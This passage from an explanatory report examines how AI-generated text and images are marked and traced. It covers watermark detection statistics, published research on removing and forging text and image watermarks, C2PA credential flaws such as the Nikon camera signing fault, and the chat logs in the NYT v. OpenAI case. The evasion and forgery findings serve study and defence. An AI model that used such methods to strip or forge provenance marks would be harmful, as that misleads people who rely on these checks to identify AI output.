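| Positive results that are correct | 400 of 495 (81%) | 85 of 180 (47%) |

If the detector catches 80% of marked passages, about one in five of the passages it flags is actually unmarked. If it catches only 17%, more than half are unmarked, so a lecturer who accused every student whose work was flagged would be wrong more often than right. At 17%, a negative result also adds almost no information, because 5% of all the passages tested are marked, and so are 4.2% of those the detector doesn't flag.

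The result depends heavily on how common marked text is. If only 50 of the 10,000 passages carried the watermark, the detector would find 40 of them at an 80% detection rate and wrongly report about 100 others, so 71% of its reports would be false. In 2024, OpenAI raised similar concerns about an earlier text watermark, worrying that a detector could unfairly affect some groups, such as non-native English speakers who use ChatGPT to improve their English (The Decoder, 2024). In such cases the detector may be right about the watermark, and the injustice would come from treating it as proof of cheating.

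A university could get better evidence by testing several pieces of a student's work. If the detector's errors are independent, the probability of false positives on two essays is one in 10,000. Even if both are marked, the student might have an innocent explanation. Anthropic warns that the watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. A translation by Claude is also marked throughout, even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chose every word.

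A lower false positive rate would also help, and recent research suggests it is achievable. Mistral tested its method on 256-token outputs with a target of one false positive in 1,000 and found the mark in 91% to 95% of the marked outputs. At 91%, the university would get 455 correct reports and only nine or ten false ones.

Mistral also reports that its method outperformed versions of SynthID-Text and textGrain in those tests. Mistral ran the tests on open models, so they don't measure the detectors that Anthropic and OpenAI operate. OpenAI says that textGrain matched or exceeded the other methods it tested, including SynthID for text, but it gave no figures for the comparison. Both companies were evaluating their own products, so an independent test on the same passages would be better evidence than either claim. Anthropic's two explanations of its watermark give no detection rates, so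 the calculations for textGrain can't simply be repeated for Claude.

### Removing a mark

Anthropic acknowledges that a complete rewrite removes Claude's watermark, while light editing probably leaves some of it. It adds that people could reasonably dispute whether completely rewritten text is still AI-generated. This is a fair point when a person rewrites every sentence, but a weaker one when another AI model does, because the text is still AI-generated but no longer carries Claude's watermark.

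OpenAI knew about this problem before it released textGrain. In August 2024, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported on its work, the company confirmed that it had built a text watermark and a detector. According to The Decoder, the detector worked well on paraphrased text but poorly on text that had been translated or rewritten by another model, and OpenAI called bypassing it "trivial". OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) explained that its teams had given priority to images and sound. Both the 2024 findings, which concern an earlier watermark, and the 17% figure for textGrain describe OpenAI's own systems rather than academic imitations.

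Researchers have since made removal more systematic. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) summarizes work by Diaa and colleagues, who in 2025 trained openly available models to paraphrase text so that its watermark disappeared. The models evaded every watermark they were tested on with negligible loss of quality, and the results carried over to watermarks they weren't trained against. The researchers didn't need to query a detector, so keeping detectors private would not have stopped them. Their paper came out before Claude's mark and textGrain were in use.

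The legal obstacle is also modest. According to *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the EU's Code requires providers to forbid users from removing the watermark. But a provider can hardly enforce this against someone who copies an answer into another company's product, where the provider has no record of what happens next. In *Detecting AI fingerprints*, the think tank Brookings argues for the modest goal of making evasion harder, so that most AI-generated content from popular models can be identified. It expects watermarks to be of limited use in high-stakes settings. OpenAI's results support that view, since the people with the most to lose from detection have the strongest reason to edit.

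### Forging a mark

A forged watermark can do more harm than a missing one. A forger could get a provider blamed for text its model didn't generate, or get a student into trouble by adding a watermark to the student's essay.

Research on forging text watermarks has developed quickly. In 2024, Gu and colleagues showed that a model can learn a watermark from a platform's outputs alone, and Jovanović and colleagues reconstructed enough of a green-list watermark to imitate it. Chen and colleagues extended this to more variants in 2025. Gloaguen and colleagues responded that year with a statistical test for distinguishing such forgeries from genuinely watermarked text. An operator could use such a test to give forgeries a separate verdict, as Wang and colleagues' image detector does.

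The result closest to Claude's method comes from *DITTO* (October 2025), which reports highly effective forgery against both SynthID-Text and a green-list mark. Strengthening the forgery did not clearly reduce the quality of the text. This is good evidence of a weakness in the general method, but not that anyone has forged Claude's mark, because the experiment took place ten months before Anthropic announced the mark, and Anthropic uses its own version of the method and its own key.

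Two further attacks appeared in 2026. Zhang and colleagues developed one for any watermark that works by adjusting the model's probabilities, and Huang and colleagues trained a paraphraser to forge marks that bias the choice of words. It is unclear whether either attack would work on Claude. Anthropic describes its mark as changing only the source of randomness, so it seems to be neither type of watermark. However, Google describes its software for SynthID Text as a "logits processor", a component that adjusts the model's scores for candidate words before it chooses one, so the distinction may be less clear in practice. Gloaguen and colleagues' test succeeded against earlier forgeries, but it predates these attacks and may not catch newer ones.

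The best argument for restricting detectors is the risk of forgery. In *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, Stellman (2026) explains why AI companies closely restrict access to detectors and keys, which leaves most people unable to test a text for Claude's mark. The method can be public. Google has released SynthID Text as open source, and OpenAI plans to do the same with textGrain. But a forger who obtained the key could calculate the scores for any word and choose words that imitate the watermark.

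Access to a detector is less dangerous than access to the key, but it can still help a forger. Pang and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker could imitate a mark from the same broad family as Claude's by using a detector that scored each sentence. OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds a watermark, which reveals less to a forger but also prevents an honest investigator from distinguishing a borderline result from an overwhelming one. Mistral's detector returns the probability that unmarked text would score as high by chance, which would be far more useful to a court or a disciplinary panel. A company could offer the detailed result to vetted organizations and a simpler one to everyone else, at the risk of a leak from one of the vetted organizations.

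### Searching stored outputs

A provider can also recognize its own text without a watermark by keeping a copy of every output and searching for a match. The EU's Code encourages this logging but doesn't require it. A forger can add a convincing watermark to a defamatory article, but to get the article into Anthropic's records, they would probably have to ask Claude to write it, and that request would be logged under an account.

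Matching exact copies is easy, and a search for distinctive phrases can find excerpts and lightly edited versions. Finding paraphrases requires comparing meanings. A model converts each answer into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When someone submits a text, the service computes its vector and looks for the closest stored ones. If another model has rewritten "We are sorry about the inconvenience" as "We apologize for the trouble", the watermark is gone, but the vectors may still be close. With a suitable model, this method may also find translations.

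The storage required is considerable but affordable for a large company. A hypothetical service might write 100 million answers a day, each about 300 tokens or 1,350 bytes long. A typical cryptographic hash takes 32 bytes, and a vector of 768 four-byte numbers takes 3,072 bytes.

| What the service keeps | Storage for a year's answers | What it can match |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic hash | 1.2 terabytes | Exact copies |
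| Full text | 49 terabytes | Copies, excerpts and light edits |
| Vector | 112 terabytes | Paraphrases and perhaps translations |

The vectors take up more than twice as much space as the text. Searching them quickly also requires an index and a lot of memory, which may cost more than the storage.

False matches are a more serious difficulty. After a year, the invented service would have stored 36.5 billion answers. Even if an unrelated answer had only a one-in-a-billion chance of looking similar enough, each search would return about 36 false matches. A watermark detector's false positive rate, by contrast, doesn't rise as the service generates more text. False matches are even more likely on common subjects. Thousands of people ask how long they have to claim for a cancelled flight, and a correct answer written by a human will resemble the stored ones. The insurer would do better to search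 its own log, which might hold two million answers, and it could narrow the search by date.

Checking for a watermark first can reduce the problem. If the university in the earlier example submitted only the 495 passages in which the detector found a mark, it would expose far fewer students' essays to a search. The search would also match only about one of the detector's 95 false positives, assuming that it returned a false match for 1% of passages and that its errors were unrelated to the detector's. But this procedure would leave out the marked passages that the detector missed, including most of the paraphrased ones, for which the search is most useful.

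A correct match can provide information that a watermark can't. If the service has kept the request with the answer, a reviewer can see whether the student asked for an essay on Hamlet or pasted in a finished draft and asked for corrections. The record can also identify the account, though, as with the insurer, this may not identify the person if credentials are shared.

That detail also makes the method intrusive. The service would have to keep answers about illnesses, debts and divorces in case someone later searched for one. Storing only fingerprints reduces the exposure but doesn't remove it. A vector that captures a passage's meaning may reveal its subject, and anyone who obtains the hashes can test a guess at a short answer by hashing the guess. A public search tool would create another risk, since an employer could submit part of an employee's anonymous complaint to learn whether an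 AI model had helped to write it. The service could reduce that risk by limiting access to vetted investigators and returning only a yes or no unless a court orders more.

The method is also limited because Anthropic normally deletes unflagged API requests within 30 days. To recognize an article that appeared two months later, it would have to keep outputs or fingerprints for longer. A watermark in that article would still be readable if nobody had rewritten the text and Anthropic still had the key.

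## Marks on images and the Nikon forgery

Unlike an answer in a chat window, an image file can carry a signed credential. OpenAI signs its images under a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, the BBC, Google and Microsoft. Several camera makers use the same standard. In September 2025, a photographer showed that a Nikon camera would sign a picture it had not taken. Withdrawing the false signatures was harder than fixing the camera.

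### How a Content Credential works

When Easel finishes the flood picture, its software writes a list of statements about the file, which C2PA calls assertions. They record that an AI model created the picture, along with the model's version, the time and the mark identifier M-307. Another assertion contains a hash of the file, which binds the list to this picture. The software then refers to all the assertions in a single claim and signs the claim with Easel's secret key. The assertions, claim and signature form a manifest, which usually sits inside the image file. The hash can't cover the manifest's own bytes, because the manifest isn't finished when the hash is computed. The standard therefore lets software exclude a range of bytes from the hash.

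Two outside organizations also add signatures. A certificate authority issues a certificate confirming that the key belongs to Easel, and C2PA maintains a trust list of authorities that checking tools must recognize. A time stamp authority receives a hash from Easel, without seeing the picture, and returns a signed record of the time. Years later, a checker can use this record to confirm that Easel signed while its certificate was still valid.

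A checking tool then works through the evidence:

| Check | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The protected bytes have not changed since signing | Whether the picture was genuine when the signer received it |
| Signature | The holder of the secret key signed these statements | Whether the statements are true |
| Certificate | An authority on the trust list vouched for the signer | Whether the signer's product has a fault |
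| Time stamp | The signature existed by that time | When somebody made or took the picture |
| Revocation, if the tool checks it | Nobody has withdrawn the certificate | Faults that nobody has reported |

The signer is usually a product or a company. Since version 2.0, C2PA's specification has covered only the hardware and software that make and sign claims, while earlier versions also covered people. A credential can still include a statement about a person's identity, but other standards determine the statement's format and how far to trust it.

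If a news agency crops the picture in software that supports the standard, the software can add a second manifest that refers to Easel's, so a reader can see both steps.

Even an accurate credential can mislead. C2PA gives the example of someone photographing a high-definition television. The camera correctly signs what came through its lens, but a viewer may mistake the photo for one of a real event.

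### A camera that signed the wrong picture

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released an update for its Z6III camera that added signed credentials, mainly for media organizations and others who need trustworthy pictures. The photographer Adam Horshack soon found a fault. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability*, a feature that combines several exposures accepted a picture from outside the camera, and the camera signed the result as its own.

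The hash matched the file, the key was Nikon's, and the certificate was genuine, so Horshack hadn't broken any cryptography. These checks cover what happens from signing onward, but the mistake came earlier, when the camera accepted a picture without checking where it came from. PetaPixel suggested that Nikon could make the feature reject unsigned pictures or stop signing combined exposures.

Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service. Over the following weeks, Horshack got his camera to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* reports that the suspension stopped cameras from obtaining new certificates, but cameras that already had one could still sign images. They lost their certificates only when their owners connected them to Nikon's online service.

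Nikon then emailed its users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued between the launch and the suspension. Honest photographers therefore lost their credentials, as Horshack did. C2PA also allows a company to revoke only the signatures made after a certain time, so if a thief steals a key in June, the photographs from May can remain valid. That wouldn't have helped Nikon, because the fault had existed since the launch.

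Even then, some checking tools went on accepting the forged files. C2PA's software could look up whether Nikon had revoked a certificate, but the tools didn't do so by default. When Horshack forced the check, his forgeries failed it, and he asked the developers of one tool to make the check standard. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, tested a forged image more than six months after the revocation. Adobe's tool reported a valid signature and another tool, Verifieddit, an invalid one, and neither mentioned that Nikon had revoked the certificate. (PetaPixel reported the revocation in September, while Golaszewski and colleagues date it to November.)

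The practical harm was probably small. *Photo news*, a column on the German technology site heise, points out that few people used the system, so few fake photographs are likely to have resulted. But whether a newspaper accepted one could have depended on which tool its picture editor used.

### What AI services sign

An AI service also signs whatever its own software passes to the signing step. Suppose someone uploads a genuine photograph of a flood to Easel and asks it to straighten the horizon. Easel adds its credential and watermark to the nearly identical picture it returns. If the credential records only that Easel produced the file, the user can claim that the real photograph was AI-generated. Nikon's fault had the opposite effect, making a synthetic picture look real.

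As with OpenAI's checking tool, a positive result would show only that Easel had processed the file. Easel could provide more information by listing the uploaded photograph as an ingredient in the manifest and recording an edit rather than a creation. It could also log the upload's hash under the same request identifier, so that an investigator could tell an edited upload from a generated image even if the manifest was lost.

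The log would also help Easel find a fault like Nikon's. Each signature should match a record of the model generating or editing a picture. If a user passed a finished file straight to the signing step, the signature would have no matching record, and a daily comparison of signatures and records would reveal it. As far as the published accounts show, Nikon had no central log from Horshack's camera to compare in this way.

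An AI service can also keep its signing key on its own servers, whereas a camera's owner has physical access to the device. Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, published an AI-generated image whose credential identified it as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel Camera app, although that app holds the highest security rating in C2PA's certification programme.

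### The 2026 security analysis

Golaszewski and colleagues work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the security company Hacker Factor and the US National Security Agency (NSA). They examined C2PA's specification, several checking tools and the product certification programme, and carried out what they call the first formal analysis of the core protocols. In a formal analysis, researchers describe each participant's messages mathematically and use software to look for cases where participants end up with conflicting information, for example about when somebody signed a file.

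Golaszewski and colleagues judged C2PA against five goals. C2PA itself set two of them, claiming that a checker can detect tampering with a credential and with the protected part of a file. The researchers added that signer and checker should agree on the time, that certified checkers should agree with each other, and that checkers should detect a change to any part of the file. They concluded that C2PA also fails to meet its own two goals, though it could fairly object to being marked down on the other three. It fails its own goals mainly because certified checkers don't have to look for revoked certificates. If a checker accepts a key that the signer has withdrawn, someone who holds that key can alter a picture and sign it again.

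C2PA made the revocation check optional partly for privacy. Its specification permits a checker to ask an online service about a single certificate, which may reveal what a reader is looking at, but forbids the older method of downloading a complete list of revoked certificates. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that this is backwards, because downloading the whole list doesn't reveal which certificate prompted the request. C2PA also allows the signer to obtain the certificate's status when signing and attach it, but this wouldn't have exposed Horshack's pictures, because Nikon hadn't yet revoked any certificates.

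The formal analysis found that someone can replace one time stamp with another without invalidating the signature, because the time stamp covers the signature but nothing in the signed data refers back to the time stamp. If the time stamp authority is honest, the replacement should only make a signature look newer than it is. That could still harm a photographer who needs to prove that a picture existed before a certain date.

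Google's Pixel 10 Pro put location data in the excluded range of bytes so that a photographer could remove it for privacy without invalidating the signature. This also let the researchers change the location in one photograph, and a certified checker displayed the false location without a warning. They suggest using additional signatures to permit such removals. The weakness had still not been fixed in October, when Buchanan (2026), in *How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, published a picture whose credential seemed to show that winning lottery numbers had existed hours before the draw.

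A credential can also stop working without any tampering. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the checks in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. The researchers attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. This is a serious shortcoming for an archive, because C2PA is designed to let people validate a manifest indefinitely and US law requires officials to keep some election records for 22 months.

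Golaszewski and colleagues are equally critical of certification, which relies largely on companies' own reports and doesn't include an inspection of the source code. By contrast, the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that promotes Content Credentials, calls the certification programme "a critical layer of trust and accountability" in *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*. C2PA doesn't appear to have published a direct reply to the analysis, but the researchers say that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, adopted some of their suggestions. Version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their concerns.

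The researchers call C2PA promising but advise against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. This advice is reasonable when the credential is the only evidence. If Easel can also find M-307 in its own log, with the same time and hash, an investigator has a second source that doesn't depend on the certificate or the time stamp authority.

### Why services add a watermark

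Even a perfect credential is useless once it is removed from the file, and C2PA does not prevent complete removal. A screenshot creates a new file with none of the old metadata. Uploading, resizing or converting a picture can also remove the manifest, or leave it in place with a hash that no longer matches the image. OpenAI began adding credentials to DALL·E 3 images in 2024. In May 2026 it added SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, to images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API, so that some evidence could survive the loss of the metadata.

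*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) explains how Google built the watermark and reports that it had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. A neural network called the encoder makes slight changes to a picture, and a second network, the decoder, learns to recognize them. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, Google can use it with any image model. The team trained both networks on altered pictures so that the mark would survive ordinary handling, and chose 30 kinds of alteration that a large system should withstand, such as rotation, compression, filters and overlaid text.

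How well a watermark survives depends on the watermark and the alteration. In *MarkNull*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested eight other watermarks that store a string of bits. After compression, blurring, added noise or a change in brightness or contrast, the decoders still read between 90% and 95% of the bits correctly on average, compared with 50% for guessing. But one watermark dropped to 54% after added noise, and another to 51% after a change in contrast. A service using either one would lose the mark in everyday editing.

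OpenAI's public checking tool looks for both layers. It now accepts PDFs as well as images and audio, and developers can build the check into their own products. The tool detects only OpenAI's marks, and many other companies add none. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey which found that only 38% of the AI image generators examined had adequate watermarking and 18% used C2PA-style labels. The EU's two-layer rule may have raised these figures since.

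Camera makers face the same loss of metadata. heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* reports that Nikon and the news agency AFP have been developing a watermark to help people verify a photograph after its metadata is lost.

### Recovering a lost credential

A watermark usually holds much less information than a credential, but it can hold a number that leads to a stored copy of the credential. NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), written with partners in Australia, Canada and Britain, calls this arrangement a Durable Content Credential, which combines signed metadata with a watermark and a fingerprint.

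Suppose a platform has stripped the credential from Easel's flood picture. A checker reads M-307 from the watermark, requests the matching manifest from Easel's storage and verifies its signature. The hash in the manifest no longer matches the picture because the platform has compressed it, so the checker compares the picture with the stored fingerprint, which tolerates small changes. If they match, a reader can see the original credential again, but the match doesn't prove that every pixel is the same.

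Reading the number is harder than detecting the mark. SynthID-O, the version of the watermark that Google offers to partners, can hold 136 bits. If an alteration leaves each bit with a 99% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance of reading all 136 correctly is

0.99¹³⁶ ≈ 25%.

The detector could show with near certainty that the picture had a watermark and still fail three times out of four to recover the number. To make recovery more reliable, a service could use a forty-bit number, which is long enough to give each of a trillion pictures a different one, and store it three times, taking a majority vote on each bit. At the same error rate, this would raise the chance of recovering the full number to about 99%, but it would leave little space for other data.

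The watermark also makes the fingerprint more reliable. Fingerprint searches, like searches of stored text, produce more false matches as the database grows. A checker that has the number M-307 avoids this problem because it needs to compare the picture with only one record. Gowal and colleagues suggest requiring both the right number and a matching fingerprint as a defence against forgery. If a forger copied M-307 onto a picture of a burning hospital, the picture would then fail the fingerprint test.

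The arrangement depends on Easel keeping the manifest and the fingerprint. Gowal and colleagues expect a service to keep fingerprints only for a limited time, because of storage costs and the growing number of false matches. Easel also learns from the lookup that somebody is checking a particular picture, which a journalist may prefer to keep private.

### When the two layers disagree

A tool normally checks the credential and the watermark separately, so both can pass even when their information about the picture conflicts. Nemecek and colleagues show that this can happen without anyone breaking the cryptography. Editing software may sign an AI-generated picture and record only an edit, since C2PA doesn't require signers to disclose that AI was involved. The signature is valid, and the AI service's watermark is still in the pixels.

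What a checker can reasonably conclude depends on the combination:

| Credential | AI watermark found | No AI watermark found |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, discloses AI | AI generated or edited the picture | AI was probably involved; the watermark may be damaged or may never have existed |
| Valid, does not mention AI | The accounts conflict, and someone should investigate | The credential is the only evidence, so everything depends on the signer |
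| Missing or invalid | An AI tool probably processed the picture, but the details are lost | No conclusion |

Horshack's pug would fall in the middle row. If the image had an AI watermark, the conflict between the two layers would warn even a checker who had never heard of the fault. Otherwise, neither layer would reveal the forgery, and the checker would have to know about Nikon's revocation.

Nemecek and colleagues tested a checker that reads both layers together, and it classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including copies they compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. The test was fairly easy, however, because all the images came from 500 AI-generated pictures with one kind of watermark, and nobody tried to remove it. The researchers also signed the credentials with a certificate they had made themselves, which a tool enforcing C2PA's trust list would not have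 recognized. The result shows, unsurprisingly, that comparing the layers is simple when both are readable.

A conflict between marks is harder to interpret. Suppose a newspaper receives the flood picture with a valid credential from an editing program and an OpenAI watermark. The editor shouldn't let the valid signature outweigh the watermark, because the signature doesn't show that the history is complete. But the watermark doesn't show that the flood is invented, since the photographer may have used ChatGPT to remove a speck of dust from a real photograph, or a forger may have added the mark to discredit it. It is sensible to treat the picture as unverified and ask the sender for the earlier versions.

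If the credential came directly from a camera and its hash still matches the pixels, nobody can have added the watermark after the camera signed the picture. Either the watermark was already in what the camera recorded or accepted, the detector made a mistake, or someone misused the camera's key. If an editing program signed the picture later, a forger could have added the watermark at any point before that signature. An investigator should find out which step each signature covers before deciding whether to trust the credential or the watermark.

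OpenAI's tool might not show the user such a conflict. It looks for OpenAI's watermark and credentials associated with OpenAI, so the newspaper would have to open the editing program's credential in another checker.

### Tests of removal and forgery

Determined attackers can remove image watermarks, including SynthID. Cao and colleagues tested nine removal methods on 20 marked pictures from Google's Imagen 3 model, and eight defeated detection every time. The quality of the results varied widely, from 1.21 to 3.87 for the successful methods on the researchers' own combined scale, where higher is better. The unsuccessful method scored 4.07. Twenty pictures is a small sample, and a method that worked 86% of the time would succeed on all 20 in about one test out of twenty. The pictures all came from Imagen 3, so the result may not apply exactly to OpenAI's images.

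Removing a mark can leave other evidence. In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) tested six removal methods and trained detectors to recognize the traces of each. With the false positive rate set at about 1%, the detectors identified at least 99% of the altered pictures. Of 750 pictures examined from five of the methods, only one had lost the watermark, stayed close to the original and escaped the detector.

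These detectors were trained on examples of the methods they were meant to detect, so they might miss a new one. In one experiment, an existing detector missed almost all of the pictures after further changes were made to them, although a newly trained detector could again tell them from ordinary images. Goonatilake and Ateniese also show that removal without any trace is possible in theory, under idealized conditions.

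As with text watermarks, a 1% false positive rate would make most reports wrong if very few of the pictures tested had a removed watermark. A trace is therefore a reason to look more closely at a picture. The trace doesn't identify the service that made the picture, and an editor can't match it to an entry in Easel's log.

A better detector can sometimes recover a mark that seemed to be gone. *PGID* (2026) describes a detection method that found nearly 100% of the watermarks in pictures that had been through one type of removal, after the standard detectors had missed almost all of them. This favours services that improve their detectors over time. Gowal and colleagues note that Google can update SynthID's decoder at any time, but can't change the watermarks on pictures already in circulation.

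Forgery results vary just as much. In the *PGID* tests, standard detectors accepted nearly 100% of forged pictures as watermarked. On one set of images, Wang and colleagues found that the detector for an undefended watermark accepted between 75% and 99% of forgeries, depending on the forgery and the model behind it. Adding one existing defence cut this to between 1% and 17%. *CHORD* (2026) reports a similar contrast between two watermarks for a different type of image model. The older watermark's detector accepted 96% of forgeries and the new one's accepted 2%, close to the 1% of unmarked pictures that both would accept by chance. The new watermark's detector missed 3% of genuine marked pictures, while the older one's missed none.

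All these forgery figures come from academic watermarks, so they don't show how often anyone could forge SynthID. Gowal and colleagues trained SynthID to make each mark depend on the picture. This should make it harder to copy a mark to another picture, but it is a design goal, not a measured forgery rate. Until independent researchers publish a forgery rate for SynthID, a positive result on an embarrassing picture is better evidence when a credential or log entry supports it.

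### Whether a public detector helps attackers

Attackers can use a public detector to check whether they have removed a mark or forged one that passes. Gowal and colleagues consider a detector safest when only the company can use it, and they expect the risk to grow as access widens. When they wrote in October 2025, Google offered its verification service only to trusted testers. Seven months later, OpenAI opened a tool that lets anyone check its images for a SynthID mark.

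As with text watermarks, keeping the detector secret does little to prevent removal. Cao and colleagues' own method needs no access to a detector, and it was one of the methods that removed the watermark from all 20 SynthID pictures. Secrecy matters more against forgery, since Wang and colleagues' low forgery rates depend on the forger having no way to query the detector.

A company can reduce the risk without closing the tool. Gowal and colleagues suggest limiting how many queries a user can make, and OpenAI limits use of its verification API, though organizations can apply for higher limits. A service could also look for people who submit hundreds of slightly different versions of one picture, much as Anthropic looks for users who repeatedly trigger its classifiers. It would then have to keep some record of the uploads, even if only their fingerprints, and the EU's Code limits what signatories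 may keep.

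## Chat logs as evidence in The New York Times v. OpenAI

An outsider who needs an operator's event log may have to ask a court for it, as news publishers have been doing since 2024 in a copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft. The New York Times sued in December 2023 over the use of its articles to build and run ChatGPT, and the Daily News, the Center for Investigative Reporting and others have since joined the case, according to O'Brien and Noveck's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI argues that training on publicly available text is fair use, a US doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The publishers wanted the output logs, OpenAI's stored copies of conversations, to find out what ChatGPT had been giving its users.

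### The order to keep deleted chats

Some of those conversations no longer existed, because users can delete a chat or hold a temporary one, and OpenAI normally erases both. In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to stop the deletions. Ona T. Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, refused to order wholesale preservation but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted. By May she still didn't know whether it would. Wang's *Order* (2025), dated 13 May, directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

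According to OpenAI, this covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team and most API customers. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention agreements, whose requests and answers OpenAI doesn't store.

OpenAI (2025) asked Wang to reconsider, arguing that the order made it disregard legal, contractual and ethical commitments to hundreds of millions of people. It added that it had kept tens of billions of conversations and that the deleted ones would add little. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 16 May responds with the example of a hypothetical user who finds a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT without paying, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything. If people like that delete more chats than others do, the remaining chats will make the practice look rarer than it was. Wang did not claim to know that this had happened, but she invited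 both sides to suggest ways to check whether deleted chats differed from the rest.

At a hearing later that month, she said the order was "not forever" and that the chats would not become public, as Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reports. OpenAI took its objection to Sidney Stein, the district judge above her. He upheld the order in June and said it was a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they may be infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months.

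### Twenty million conversations

The publishers asked OpenAI for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, and accepted its offer of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then proposed to search these itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details. She later ordered it to give the same logs to a group of authors who are suing it, according to OpenAI's December 2025 objection.

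OpenAI again objected on privacy grounds. In *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), the company wrote that 800 million people use ChatGPT each week, some of them for the most personal parts of their lives. In court, OpenAI (2025) argued that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. In a letter to Wang, the publishers called the privacy concern a pretext (News Plaintiffs, 2025).

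Stein affirmed Wang's decision on 5 January 2026. According to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, he found that she had weighed users' privacy against the relevance of the logs. She had relied on three protections: the limit of 20 million logs, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting the publishers' use of the logs. OpenAI had cited a case about wiretaps, but Stein thought ChatGPT users had a weaker privacy claim because they had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily. That is a fair distinction from secret recording, but it is less convincing as an account of what users agreed to, since someone who asks a chatbot about a rash hasn't chosen to show the question to a newspaper's lawyers.

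### What a sample can show

OpenAI has called the reproduction of articles in ChatGPT's answers "a rare bug", and its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* accuses the newspaper of manipulating prompts to produce its examples. Even if the accusation is right, the examples prove that ChatGPT could reproduce an article. They don't show how often it did so for ordinary users. That frequency matters because courts deciding on fair use consider the effect on the market for the original work, and the Times loses no readers when a lawyer extracts an article for a court filing.

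The publishers were looking for two kinds of use in the logs. In the first, the model reproduces text it learned in training. In the second, called grounding, ChatGPT fetches a news page while answering a question and bases its answer on that page.

A random sample can turn either into a rate. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 reproduces a long passage from an article. The number found in a sample will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of roughly the square root of the expected number. About 95% of samples would give results in these ranges:

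| Conversations sampled | Expected to contain a passage | Likely range | Estimated rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 |
| 1 million | 10 | 4 to 17 | 0.4 to 1.7 |
| 20 million | 200 | 172 to 228 | 0.86 to 1.14 |
| 120 million | 1,200 | 1,132 to 1,268 | 0.94 to 1.06 |

Twenty million conversations are more than enough to estimate an overall rate, and the publishers' larger request would have made the estimate only slightly more precise. The extra conversations would have helped more with narrow questions, such as how often ChatGPT reproduced articles from one small magazine.

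OpenAI's figure of 99.99% irrelevant conversations also weakens the request less than it seems to, because up to 2,000 of the 20 million would still be relevant, and the irrelevant ones are needed to work out what share that is. OpenAI could have supplied the total number of conversations with its search results, but the publishers would have had to trust that the search had found everything relevant, including loosely reworded passages.

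A larger sample does not correct a bias, however. If users deleted 10% of all conversations, and the deleted ones contained copied passages five times as often as the rest, a rate of 1 per 100,000 among the surviving chats would mean a true overall rate of 1.4 per 100,000. A sample of 20 million surviving chats would give an estimate between 0.86 and 1.14 per 100,000, a narrow range that excludes the true rate. The actual sample excludes temporary chats, deleted chats and those of Enterprise customers, according to the law firm Anderson Kill, so it can't provide a rate for them.

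Wang ordered a test of whether the deleted chats were different, and OpenAI ran searches on the recent logs it still held in searchable form. The result is redacted in the public version of the publishers' July 2026 motion for sanctions, News Plaintiffs (2026). In it, the publishers allege that OpenAI replaced more than a million of the selected conversations because it had since deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They put the replacements at 10% of the sample, though these two figures come to nearer 9%. Replacements chosen at random would do little harm if the lost conversations were typical, but the publishers say the changes left the sample with too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched web pages.

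### What de-identification removes

OpenAI used software to de-identify the chat logs, which means removing or masking details that could identify a person, such as names, email addresses and phone numbers. It also put technical limits on what the publishers could copy or print.

The rest of a conversation can still identify a user. Suppose a user mentions living in a town of 20,000 people, teaching at a school and having an illness that affects one person in 2,000. About ten people in the town would have the illness. If one resident in 50 is a teacher, the expected number of teachers among them is 0.2, so anyone who knows of one has probably found the user. Software that searches for names and numbers wouldn't necessarily remove any of those three facts. Anderson Kill considers it unclear how thorough OpenAI's process was.

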